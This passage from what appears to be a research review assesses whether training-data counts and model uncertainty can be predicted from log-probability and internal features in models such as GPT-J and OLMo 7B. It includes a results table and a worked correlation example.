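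Merullo and colleagues then tried to predict training counts from the model. They trained one predictor on the log-probability of the right answer and the model's accuracy, and another on those two plus measures of how well the formula worked. On kinds of fact it hadn't seen, the predictor with the formula measures estimated the answer's count to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, with a typical error of a factor of about 8. The predictor without them barely beat guessing, and its typical error was a factor of about 67.

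They also trained predictors on one model and tested them on the other. The table gives the percentage of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count:

| Count predicted | Tested on | Formula measures | Log-probability and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | GPT-J | 65 | 42 | 31 |
| Answer | OLMo 7B | 49 | 41 | 41 |
| Subject and answer together | GPT-J | 76 | 66 | 57 |
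| Subject and answer together | OLMo 7B | 68 | 60 | 67 |

The predictor was clearly better than guessing when it estimated how common an answer is in GPT-J's training data, but barely better when it estimated how often a subject and answer occur together, which is closer to what the hypothesis is about. Individual predictions can also be far off. Princess Diana appears about 27,000 times there, but the prediction was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

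The poor result for log-probability seems to conflict with Ni and colleagues' finding that confidence rose with co-occurrence for films and songs. But Ni and colleagues compared films with films, while Merullo and colleagues tested the predictor on kinds of fact it had not been trained on. The same probability can go with very different counts for a capital city and for someone's mother, so a test of the hypothesis should compare questions of the same kind.

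### Why question log-probability may be a weak predictor

If a model's uncertainty depends on whether it recognises a name and can recall the fact, question log-probability measures the wrong thing. It includes the name, but it also includes every other word. Suppose the name's contribution varies between questions with a standard deviation of 4 nats, and the other words' contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. If uncertainty has a correlation of −0.5 with the first and none with the second, its correlation with the whole question's log-probability is

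$$-0.5 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2 + 10^2}} \approx -0.19$$

These made-up numbers show how a moderate effect of the name can almost disappear in the probability of the whole sentence. Rare facts about famous people would weaken the correlation further, because they pair a familiar name with an unfamiliar fact.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Ferrando and colleagues found features for names because they compared known names with unknown ones, and Merullo and colleagues likewise studied only subjects and answers. Neither search would have found a signal for an unfamiliar sentence, so one could exist and also affect uncertainty. The interventions on familiarity or refusal also used mostly small models. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, all had at most 9 billion parameters, and even these small models differ in how they handle unfamiliar questions.

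Researchers with data like that of Kossen and colleagues could compare how well a question's log-probability and the hidden state at the end of the question predict semantic entropy. This would take little extra work, because one run of the model produces both. They could also test whether log-probability improves the prediction once the hidden state is included.
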